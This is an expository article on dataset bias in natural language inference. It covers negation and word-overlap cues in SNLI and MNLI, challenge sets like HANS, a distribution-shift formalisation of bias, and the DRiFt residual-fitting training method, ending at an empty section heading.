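# Dataset bias as distribution shift: why models learn cues that work on one dataset and fail elsewhere

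## Negation and other cues in natural language inference data

Dataset bias is a flaw in a machine learning model's training examples in which a superficial feature, or cue, predicts the right answer in one dataset but not in general. A model that relies on the cue scores well on test examples from the same dataset and poorly on others, so its score on the same dataset overstates its ability. Researchers have found such cues in tests of reading comprehension, paraphrase detection and answering questions about pictures. Much of the work on text concerns natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a single word like "not" can strongly predict the answer.

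The term "dataset bias" comes from computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros studied object recognisers that lose accuracy when moved from one collection of images to another. He, Zha and Wang applied the term to text in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) and defined it in terms of a change in the relation between cue and label.

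### The task and its two main datasets

An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to choose one of three labels. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false given the premise, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine which. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

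Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original captions became the premises and the new ones the hypotheses. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, two orders of magnitude more than any comparable resource at the time, split almost equally among the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label independently. At least three of the five judgments agreed for 98% of these pairs, so incorrect labels are not SNLI's main problem.

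Photo captions cover a narrow range of language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone conversations. The resulting Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs. Its training set draws on five of the genres, and its test set has a "matched" half from the same five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

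In both projects, workers had to write many false sentences on demand, and the quickest way to write one is to negate the premise. For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", an MNLI worker wrote "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

### Guessing the label without the premise

The label of an NLI pair describes how two sentences relate, but a classifier can often predict it from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* using fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Given only the hypotheses, fastText reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always picking the most common label yields 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, where the most common label yields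 about 35%.

They called the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts and traced them to shortcuts that workers take. Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. So is "sleeping", because a sleeping person contradicts almost any caption about an activity, and so is "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses often use general words ("animal", "instrument", "outdoors"), while neutral ones tend to add a cause or a purpose. Some of this may come from the instructions, whose sample answers about the two dogs contain "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), whereas 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

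To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Since p(word, label) equals p(word) × p(label | word), this reduces to log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. The value is zero if the word does not change the probability of the label, and positive if the word makes the label more likely.

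*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) counts how often individual words in SNLI hypotheses occur with each label. For "no", the share of contradictions is 0.84. The base rate is close to one third, because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. The ratio is 0.84 / 0.333 = 2.52, or 1.33 bits as a base-2 logarithm. With three equally common labels, the maximum for any word and label is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. "Nobody" reaches this maximum because all 52 of its occurrences are in contradictions.

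Raw PMI overrates rare words, since a word that occurs only once is perfectly associated with the label of that one example. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the counts. For a word with 52 occurrences, all in contradictions, adding 100 to each of the three label counts makes the share of contradictions 152 out of 352, or 43%, and lowers the PMI to 0.37 bits. A word with 5,200 such occurrences would still have a PMI of 1.53 bits. The words at the top of their ranking are therefore both strongly associated with a label and reasonably common, though Gururangan and colleagues stress that even these appear in a small part of the data. The 67% comes from many weak habits combined rather than from any single word.

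PMI also measures only association, so a word's score is the same whether the association comes from meaning or from a worker's habit. "Animal" is associated with entailment partly because of its meaning, since a dog in a field is also an animal in a field. Some researchers later took the stricter view that every such single-word correlation is spurious.

Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten NLI datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. The network beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on the MNLI development sets. Its proportional gains over the baseline were largest on these two, the only datasets of the ten for which people were asked to write hypotheses. On four others, including one in which workers only labelled pairs generated by rules, the network did no better than the baseline.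 Poliak and colleagues decline to draw a general rule about construction methods from this, which seems right given that only two datasets had hypotheses written on request.

Their closer look at two of the other datasets shows that a high hypothesis-only score establishes that the hypothesis carries information about the label, but not what that information is. One dataset contains statements about the participants in an event. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", but a person could do the same without a premise by using knowledge about the world, so calling this an artifact would be a stretch. In the other dataset, the cue seems to have been bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. Hypothesis-only baselines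 remain in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes one that runs on ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model, and it too achieves non-trivial accuracy.

The data contain these cues, but a model that sees both sentences might ignore them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which their fastText classifier had labelled correctly, and a "hard" part, which it had not. They then retrained three strong NLI models of the day on the full training data. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the models rely on the same cues as fastText, although pairs that fastText gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons. The models clearly also used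 the premise, since 72.7% is far above the one third expected from guessing.

Gururangan and colleagues warn against trying to fix the bias by removing the easy examples. Deleting all contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed pairs, and it would become a cue for those labels instead. As they point out, no individual example is wrong; the problem is how often each kind of example occurs.

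### Test sets that break the cue

A more direct way to catch a model relying on a cue is to test it on a challenge set, a collection of new examples written so that the cue no longer predicts the label. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, distinguishes adversarial evaluation, which uses examples designed to fool a model, from stress tests, which test it on types of problem that earlier models got wrong. The best-known adversarial evaluation in NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built around word overlap and introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

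The MNLI training set contains 2,158 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and the label is entailment, but only 261 with the same overlap and a different label. A model that predicts entailment from this overlap would be right about nine times in ten on such pairs, so training does little to push it toward a better rule. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut.

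McCoy and colleagues distinguished three overlap patterns, each a special case of the one before. For each pattern, they wrote ten sentence templates, five in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it does not. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose words that were plausible in every role, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis because it was absurd, and used only verbs that appear in the MNLI training set at least 50 times in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives the patterns and the accuracy of BERT, then among the strongest pre-trained language models available, after training on MNLI.

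| Pattern | Example where it misleads | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
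| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

On the ordinary MNLI test set, the same model scored 84%. Three older models did even worse on the non-entailed pairs, with accuracies between 1% and 11%. These accuracies are far below chance because the models answered "entailment" almost every time. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

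When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its original size, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS with no loss on MNLI. This suggests that BERT was capable of the task but MNLI had failed to teach it. Architecture also plays some part. A model that ignores word order stayed at 26% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs even after the extra training, because it cannot distinguish sentences that differ only in order. After the original MNLI training, a model that takes in parse trees had also done somewhat better than the other models on two of the patterns.

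Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with 100 errors by the best sentence-encoding model on MNLI. They attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation words, which had led the model to answer "contradiction" when the label was something else. They then automatically generated large test sets based on these causes of error. Some test a skill, such as reasoning about quantities, and one introduces spelling errors. The tests relevant to cues add a distraction.

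The distraction tests rely on the fact that appending a tautology to a hypothesis doesn't change the label. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails the hypothesis joined by "and" to a tautology, and the same holds for the other two labels. For the negation test, Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. For the word-overlap test, they appended "and true is true", which lowers the proportion of words that the premise and hypothesis share.

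Accuracy on the negation test fell by an average of 23.4 percentage points across six models. The model whose errors had inspired the tests dropped from 74.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. Naik and colleagues found that the extra mistakes, compared with those on the original data, were pairs that the models wrongly called neutral. False contradictions did not increase, although they should have if the models were answering "contradiction" because they saw "not". Naik and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to the added words, which reduce overlap, and think this matters more than the negation. The other test fits that account. The phrase it added, "and true is true", contains no negation, yet by the published accuracies the same six models fell by about 17 points on average, so at most a modest part of the drop on the negation test is due to "not".

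Extra training helped less here than it did on HANS. After Naik and colleagues added the negation phrase to the training data, one simple network scored 68.9% on the negation test, close to its usual 70.2%. Its score fell to 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red", because it had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

These are results from 2018 and 2019, on models far smaller than current ones.

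### Training distribution and target distribution

The ordinary test sets of SNLI and MNLI did not reveal any of this because they came from the same source as the training examples. Statisticians describe such a source as a probability distribution over inputs x (here, pairs of sentences) and labels y. Let P be the distribution behind the training examples and Q the distribution behind the examples the model is given later, in use or in a new test. The usual method of evaluation, in which a dataset's makers set aside a random part of it, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the part they set aside, assumes that P and Q are the same.

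Accuracy on the SNLI test set is a precise estimate of performance under P. With 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of a score near 86% is about a third of a percentage point. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise, but cues that work in the training data would still work in the test data. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) points out that NLI models that exploit artifacts have an advantage on test data distributed like the training data, which inflates their results. McCoy and colleagues conclude that developers also need a test set that departs from the training distribution.

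The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). Each standard type of shift between P and Q changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y | x) stays fixed. The two halves of the MNLI test set come close to this, since their genres differ but the rule for labelling a pair is the same. Williams and colleagues found that a strong model of the time scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues also lost less than two points between the halves, which suggests that accuracy may have been stable because both halves contained the same cues. Workers wrote the hypotheses by the same procedure in all ten genres, so a test on unfamiliar text could still contain the cues their habits produced.

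In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. SNLI has equal shares of entailment, neutral and contradiction because its annotators were asked to write one hypothesis of each type. Most pairs of statements from two long reports will be neutral, even if the contradictions look just like those in SNLI.

In concept shift, the same input receives a different label, so p(y | x) changes. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise about a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are assumed to describe the same event, and neutral if they may describe different events. The same pair would therefore have different labels in two datasets with different conventions on this point.

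HANS does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Its inputs differ from MNLI's, but a careful reader would label a given pair the same way in either dataset. Models fail on HANS because the relation between one part of the input and the label changes. Full word overlap goes with entailment in 89% of the MNLI cases that McCoy and colleagues counted, but in exactly half of HANS.

The stress tests are harder to interpret for a related reason. Adding "and false is not true" to hypotheses weakens the association between "not" and contradiction, but it also produces sentences that no crowd worker would write. He et al. note that such phrases therefore introduce covariate shift as well as changing the cue, and may affect a model in other ways. Accuracy on the negation test could fall for either reason. Naik et al. found a surplus of false neutral predictions, which gives some reason to suspect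 the odd sentences more than the cue.

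## Dataset bias defined as a changed relation between cue and label

He and colleagues describe failures like those on HANS by splitting the input into a cue and a stable part. In their description, only the cue's relation to the label can differ between training and use.

### The factorisation and its assumptions

Let b(x) be the cue, such as whether the hypothesis contains "not", and let g(x) be the part of the input that He and colleagues regard as the true effect of the label. In NLI, they take g(x) to be the meaning of the two sentences and b(x) to be the writer's choice of particular words. They assume that b(x) and g(x) together represent x and are conditionally independent given the label y. This means that once the label is known, the cue gives no further information about g(x).

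The chain rule of probability turns any joint distribution of b, g and y into p(b) p(y | b) p(g | y, b). Conditional independence makes the b in the last factor redundant, which leaves

p(x, y) = p(b) p(y | b) p(g | y)

The target distribution Q factors in the same way. Dataset bias is the case in which

p(b) = q(b) and p(g | y) = q(g | y), but p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b)

For the word "not", p(b) = q(b) means that negation is as common in use as it was in training. This is doubtful. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) reports that seven of the eight corpora it examines contain substantially fewer negations than general-purpose English. The condition mainly serves to rule out the explanation that the model fails because the cue is unfamiliar.

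The condition p(g | y) = q(g | y) means that contradictory pairs conflict in meaning in the same ways and with the same frequencies in both distributions. Taken literally, this is also too strong, because people who use an NLI system won't write about the same scenes as people who caption photos. He et al. claim only that the relation does not "normally" change.

The bias is in the remaining factor, p(y | b). The crowd workers often negated the premise to write a contradiction, so "not" predicts contradiction in the training data. When the model is in use, writers may include "not" for other reasons, and the association may be weaker or absent. A model that has learned this association might classify "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" as a contradiction.

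He and colleagues write, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label." They have a practical reason for this distinction. If a feature such as the word "not" were itself biased, one could delete it from the training examples, but doing so can destroy the meaning of a sentence. They also doubt that better data collection would solve the problem, because the process that generates training examples almost always differs from the one that generates examples in use.

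Bias is therefore a property of a pair of distributions. The habit of negating premises is a bias relative to a target in which people negate for other reasons, but not relative to one whose writers share the habit, such as the ordinary SNLI test set.

### Two meanings of "label shift"

He et al. call the change in p(y | b) "label shift", which can be confusing because the term normally means a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which they cite for the term, uses it in that standard sense.

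Dataset bias is nearly the reverse of standard label shift, in which p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays fixed. By Bayes' rule, p(b | y) = p(y | b) p(b) / p(y). If p(y | b) changes while p(b) and p(y) stay fixed, then p(b | y) must change, and p(x | y) changes with it. With two labels and an informative cue, the two kinds of shift cannot occur together. Standard label shift keeps p(b | y) fixed, so changing the label proportions would also change p(b), but dataset bias requires p(b) = q(b).

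The name "label shift" makes better sense within one slice of the data. Among pairs whose hypothesis contains "not", the cue b is constant and only g and y vary. In this slice, p(g | y) is the same under P and Q but the share of contradictions differs, which matches Lipton and colleagues' definition of label shift.

The definition does not fix the overall label proportions. These are the average of p(y | b) over the values of the cue, weighted by p(b). If contradictions become rarer among pairs with "not" and nothing else changes, they also become rarer overall. Holding the proportions fixed requires assuming that contradictions become more common among pairs without "not".

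Later formulations differ on this point and in their vocabulary, so it is safer to compare their equations than their terms. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) holds p(y) fixed and lets the distribution of the cue given the label vary. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same split as He and colleagues, with "core" and "spurious" features in place of g and b, but classifies the change as a "mechanism shift" and reserves "subpopulation shift" for a change in p(y). *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) uses "subpopulation shift" to mean that groups are more or less common in the target than in training.

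### A worked example with negation

Suppose two labels, contradiction and entailment, are equally common under both P and Q, and 20% of pairs contain negation. Under P, 80% of the negated pairs are contradictions, and under Q, 50% are. Because the labels are equally common, contradictions must make up 42.5% of the other pairs under P and 50% under Q. The table gives the resulting share of each kind of pair.

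| Kind of pair | Share under P | Share under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Negated contradiction | 16% | 10% |
| Negated entailment | 4% | 10% |
| Contradiction without negation | 34% | 40% |
| Entailment without negation | 46% | 40% |

Let g be a prediction of either "contradiction" or "entailment" that is correct 75% of the time for each true label. By conditional independence, it is equally accurate with and without a negation.

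The best possible predictor under P picks the label with the higher p(y | x). Dividing the factorisation by p(x), which is the same for both labels, gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | b) p(g | y)

The odds of contradiction against entailment are therefore the odds given the cue, multiplied by the ratio of the verdict g's probability under contradiction to its probability under entailment. For a negated pair, the cue gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4. If g indicates entailment, these odds are multiplied by 25/75, or one third, which gives 4/3, a 57% probability of contradiction. The best predictor under P therefore calls every negated pair a contradiction, whatever g indicates. For pairs without negation, the cue gives odds of 42.5 to 57.5, or 0.74. Multiplying these odds by 3 or by one third makes the label that g indicates the more probable one, so the predictor follows g.

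The predictor's accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 75% = 76% under P and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 75% = 70% under Q. A predictor that uses g alone scores 75% under both. Using the cue therefore raises accuracy by one point under P and lowers it by five points under Q, where the predictor gets every negated entailment wrong. Anyone who chose between the two predictors by their accuracy on held-out data from P would choose the worse one for Q. The training has not gone wrong in any ordinary sense, because no predictor that sees only b and g can beat 76% under P.

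More generally, let c be the share of contradictions among negated pairs under P, and let a be the accuracy of g. The cue overrides g when c / (1 − c) > a / (1 − a), or equivalently when c > a. If c were 80% and a were 85%, the predictor would follow g everywhere and score 85% under both distributions. But for a negated pair that g marks as entailment, it would put the probability of contradiction at 41%, when the correct figure under Q is 15%. The cue would add nothing only if g determined the label completely, and a model's reliance on the cue would then need some other explanation.

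The accuracy lost under Q is the frequency of negation times the difference between a and the share of negation pairs that are contradictions under Q, so the result depends little on p(b) = q(b). If negation occurred in 40% of pairs in use, the predictor would score 65%, ten points below g alone. The loss is larger when the target has more negation than the training data.

The figure of 80% is invented. For SNLI, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, against 33.3% by chance. With three labels, the same comparison of c with a applies if the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two labels. Negation would then override g only if g were right less than 58.4% of the time, and even in 2018 strong models did better than that on SNLI's hard pairs. But the word "no" would override a fairly good g, because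 Poliak and colleagues found 84% of its occurrences in contradictions. And g is never equally reliable on every pair, so even a weak cue can determine the prediction where g provides little evidence.

He and colleagues designed an experiment that meets all the assumptions. They added a label name and the word "and" to the start of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, the name was the correct label with a set probability, called the cheating rate, and a random label otherwise. In the test set, it was always random. Three models trained in the ordinary way were robust to low cheating rates but lost accuracy once the rate exceeded about 0.6, and at 0.9 the drop was about 20%.

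These results agree only roughly with the rule that a model relies on the more reliable feature. A random name is correct a third of the time, so at a cheating rate r the name is correct with probability r + (1 − r)/3. The three models score between 85.3% and 90.8% on ordinary SNLI, and the name becomes more reliable than that at rates between 0.78 and 0.86. The models' accuracy began to fall at lower rates than the rule predicts, but at 0.9, where the rule predicts a collapse to one third, it fell much less. Both departures make sense if the meaning of the sentences is strong evidence on some pairs and weak evidence on others, so that the models come to rely on the cue gradually.

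### Why the training distribution cannot identify the cue

In the worked example, negation is the cue and g is the stable feature only because of what we assumed about Q. Under P, both are imperfect predictors of the label. In another possible target, R, 80% of negated pairs are still contradictions and the other pairs also keep their proportions from P, but g is a coin flip. Under R, g alone scores 50% and the best predictor under P scores 56%. The feature to distrust is now g, even though the training data are the same.

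He et al. acknowledge that without examples from Q, b(x) is unknown and good performance on Q is impossible unless additional information is available. The reason, according to Puli et al., is that any single distribution has one fixed relation between inputs and label, so it does not show which parts of that relation will change.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version, starting from an example with two binary features. The first matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. Suppose the data come in equal parts from two environments (sources with different distributions), and nobody has recorded which example came from which. In one case, the first feature is stable, matching the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the other case, the second feature is stable at 85%, while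 the first matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no method that uses only the pooled data can identify the stable feature. Their theorem shows that for each data-generating process in a broad class, another process produces the same distribution with a different set of stable features.

They also tested the example on images of handwritten digits, with shape and colour as the features. Shape was the stable feature in the first dataset and colour in the second, and in both test sets the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training relied on colour in both cases and scored 14.5% on the first test set and 80.1% on the second. A method that tries to infer the environments from the data relied on shape instead and scored 67.2% and 17.8%. It had appeared to solve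 the problem on the first dataset because its built-in preference happened to suit that dataset. A method given the environment of each example scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

Some researchers define spuriousness from the training distribution alone. In *UNMASK* (2026), an attribute a and a label y form a spurious correlation if P(y | a) differs from P(y). Under this definition, g is as spurious as negation in the worked example, because its verdict raises the probability of a label from 50% to 75%. The definition can produce a list of candidates, and *UNMASK* adds a second step to find which ones a trained model relies on. Neither step shows whether relying on them will cause harm in a given target.

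Unlabelled examples from the target can't always show whether a cue is still reliable. In the worked example, g indicates contradiction for 65% of negated pairs under P, but for 50% under both Q and R, where R makes g a coin flip. An observer without labels would notice the drop from P but couldn't tell Q from R, because their input distributions are identical. Yet a model should ignore negation under Q and rely on it under R. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports simulations in which two different shifts likewise change the inputs in the same way. A method that selects features using unlabelled target data chose each feature set as often under one shift as under the other, and its error fell between that of always keeping the doubtful feature and that of always dropping it.

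Unlabelled data become useful once someone has decided which feature is the cue. Suppose negation is the cue, g keeps its accuracy of 75%, and a share s of negated pairs are contradictions. Then g indicates contradiction in 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) of negated pairs. Setting this to 50% gives s = 50%, the correct value under Q. Cheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a family of shifts, provided that, among other conditions, the remaining features carry information about the label beyond what the designated ones carry. But their method takes the designation as an input rather than deriving it from the data.

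Training data from several known environments can help distinguish stable features from spurious ones if the distribution of the spurious features, given the stable ones, varies between environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this variation in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* Without it, even unlimited data may fail to identify the stable features. A few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. This suggests that MNLI's ten genres would be poorly suited to exposing the negation cue, because they share one writing procedure. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data do identify the stable feature, but no efficient algorithm can find it if a certain computational problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases and may have little bearing on ordinary text.

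The remaining option is to use outside knowledge, as He and colleagues do openly. They suspect negation and word overlap because they know how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Newer methods presented as unsupervised build this knowledge into their assumptions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a guarantee for recovering a spurious factor from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, but the guarantee gives no assurance if the correlation is natural. In practice, the paper recommends inspecting the candidates and making an informed judgement about whether each is worth removing.

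A challenge set such as HANS provides a specific distribution Q. A finding of bias then holds relative to that Q, which may or may not resemble text that people write.

### Is negation independent of meaning, given the label?

Conditional independence is the assumption that fits negation worst, because "not" is part of what a sentence means. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the example of the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The two contradict each other, but nobody could know that without seeing "not". They attribute the association between negation and contradiction to both the habits of crowd workers and the meaning of the word. The 2019 definition was written with crowd workers' habits in mind.

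Suppose first that g covers everything except the negation word. Then b and g are dependent given the label, because among contradictions, whether the hypothesis contains "not" is quite informative about its other words. One SNLI premise describes men turning to the camera to smile, and its contradicting hypothesis is "The man is not smiling". Without the "not", the hypothesis agrees with the premise. A contradiction without a negation, such as the one about pets sitting on a couch, must contain other content that conflicts with the premise.

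A toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows how badly the factorisation can fail in such a case. The task is to judge whether a short sentence about food is positive. A positive sentence either affirms a favourable adjective ("is delicious") or negates an unfavourable one ("isn't disappointing"), and a negative sentence does the opposite. If half the positive sentences and half the negative ones contain a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective alone gives any information about the label. Both p(y | b) and p(g | y) are always one half, so the product formula gives the two labels equal probability, even though the negation and the adjective together determine the label.

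The grammar also undermines the idea of a stable feature. If only 10% of sentences contain a negation, favourable adjectives occur in 90% of positive sentences. If half do, the figure falls to 50%. The relation between adjective and label thus changes with the frequency of negation, even though the words keep their meanings. When g depends on b given the label, p(g | y) will generally change when p(b | y) does.

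Real NLI data contain the same interaction. Negation can reverse the direction of an inference. For example, dancing entails moving, but not moving entails not dancing. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark for reasoning about negation, describes an earlier dataset built from SNLI sentences with such reversals. BERT failed on it after training on SNLI and MNLI but succeeded after further training on suitable examples. According to the paper's review of earlier work, negation is rare in common language-understanding benchmarks and often has no effect on the label when it occurs. Such data therefore give a model few training examples in which the label depends on how "not" combines with the rest of the sentence.

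The assumption is easier to defend if g is the full meaning, including the effect of "not", and b records only whether the word is present. This is probably closest to what He and colleagues intended, since they object to deleting the word because it carries meaning. Conditional independence then requires g to be equally reliable for pairs with and without a negation. That is probably false too, but a modest violation matters little. If g were right on 65% of negated pairs and 77.5% of the others, it would still score 75% overall. The best predictor under P would score 78% under P and 72% under Q, so the cue would still help under P and hurt under Q.

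A stronger violation can do harm when a training method depends on the assumption. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) independently derive the same product and warn that conditional independence will often be too strong an assumption. In one test, they added an artificial cue to MNLI, along with a marker that revealed whether the cue was reliable in each example. They trained a model in combination with a fixed model that saw only the cue. When the marker showed that the cue was unreliable, the trained model overcorrected. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by the cue, while an unbiased model would have assigned it one third.

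A weaker assumption avoids most of these difficulties. Puli and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues require only that p(g | y, b) stay fixed, so g may depend on the cue as long as it does so in the same way under P and Q. Eisenstein's grammar satisfies this condition, because the label and the presence of a negation together determine whether the adjective is favourable, however common negation is. The best predictor under P becomes

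p(y | x) ∝ p(y | b) p(g | y, b)

The factor p(y | b) still reflects the workers' habits and may change when the model is used, but the other factor now also includes b. Ignoring the cue is therefore no longer the right response to dataset bias. A model needs "not" to interpret the rest of the sentence, but makes a mistake when it also treats the word by itself as evidence for a label.

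## Training a model to discount a known cue

If only p(y | b) changes between training and use, a developer who knows the cue can estimate p(y | b) from the training data and divide it out. DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), a training procedure by He and colleagues, is based on this idea. It changes only the loss, leaving the training examples and the model's architecture as they are.

### Residual fitting

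DRiFt has two stages. The developer first trains a biased model on an insufficient part of the input, such as the hypothesis alone. This model assigns each label a probability p_s(y | x), and its weights then stay fixed. Next, the developer trains a second model, with output p_d(y | x), on the full input, but computes the loss from the product of the two:

p_a(y | x) ∝ p_s(y | x) × p_d(y | x)

Multiplying the two models' probabilities amounts to adding their scores, so the second model only has to learn what the biased model misses, which is the "residual" in the name. At test time, the developer discards the biased model and uses p_d alone.

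The factorisation explains why this should work. Under P, p(y | x) ∝ p(y | b) p(g | y). Given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss makes p_a equal to p(y | x). If the biased model has learned p(y | b) exactly, it follows that

p_d(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | b) ∝ p(g | y)

The second model therefore estimates p(g | y), the factor that the definition of dataset bias holds fixed between P and Q, rescaled to sum to one over the labels. The word "not" is still in the second model's input, but if that model also used it as evidence of contradiction, the product would count the cue twice and the loss would rise.

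In the worked example above, a negated pair that g marks as entailment has odds of 4/3 in favour of contradiction under P. The biased model gives odds of 4. Dividing the first by the second leaves odds of 1/3, or a 25% probability of contradiction, which is correct under Q.

It is correct because negated pairs in that Q are half contradictions and half entailments. In general, p_d is the best predictor when every label in the target is equally likely whatever the cue. If only 30% of negated pairs in deployment were contradictions, the best predictor would multiply p_d by those new odds. DRiFt removes the old association, but it can't learn the new odds from P.

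Without conditional independence, the same division yields p(g | y, b), the factor that Puli and colleagues' weaker assumption keeps fixed, so the derivation depends less on conditional independence than it seems to. In practice, it is harder to ensure that the biased model learns only p(y | b). A model that sees all the words in both sentences also learns some of their meaning, which leaves the second model less training signal for learning it.

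### How the loss cancels the cue

Training changes the second model's score for each label in proportion to the gap between the target (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others) and the predicted probability. This probability is p_d in ordinary training and p_a in DRiFt.

In the worked example, a second model that has learned nothing yet would give both labels 50%. In ordinary training, each negated contradiction pushes the score for contradiction up by 0.5 and each negated entailment pushes it down by 0.5. Negated contradictions make up 16% of the training pairs and negated entailments 4%, so the net push is upward (0.08 against 0.02), and the model learns that "not" indicates contradiction. In DRiFt, the combined prediction for these negated pairs gives contradiction 80%, so the upward push from each negated contradiction shrinks to 0.2 and the downward push from each negated entailment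 grows to 0.8. Since 16% × 0.2 equals 4% × 0.8, the pushes cancel and the model learns nothing from the negation.

If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 1, then p_a is also 1, so the gap is zero and the example has no effect on the second model. If the biased model gives every label the same probability, p_a equals p_d and the example counts as it would in ordinary training.

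A cruder method deletes every training example that the biased model gets right. He and colleagues tried this too, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to between 51.7% and 65.5%, depending on the biased model. With a bag-of-words biased model, two older NLI models scored 27.1% and 22.2% on SNLI, well below the 34.2% from always picking the most common label. Scores this low suggest that deletion had reversed the cues, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned it would.

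### Tests with an artificial cue

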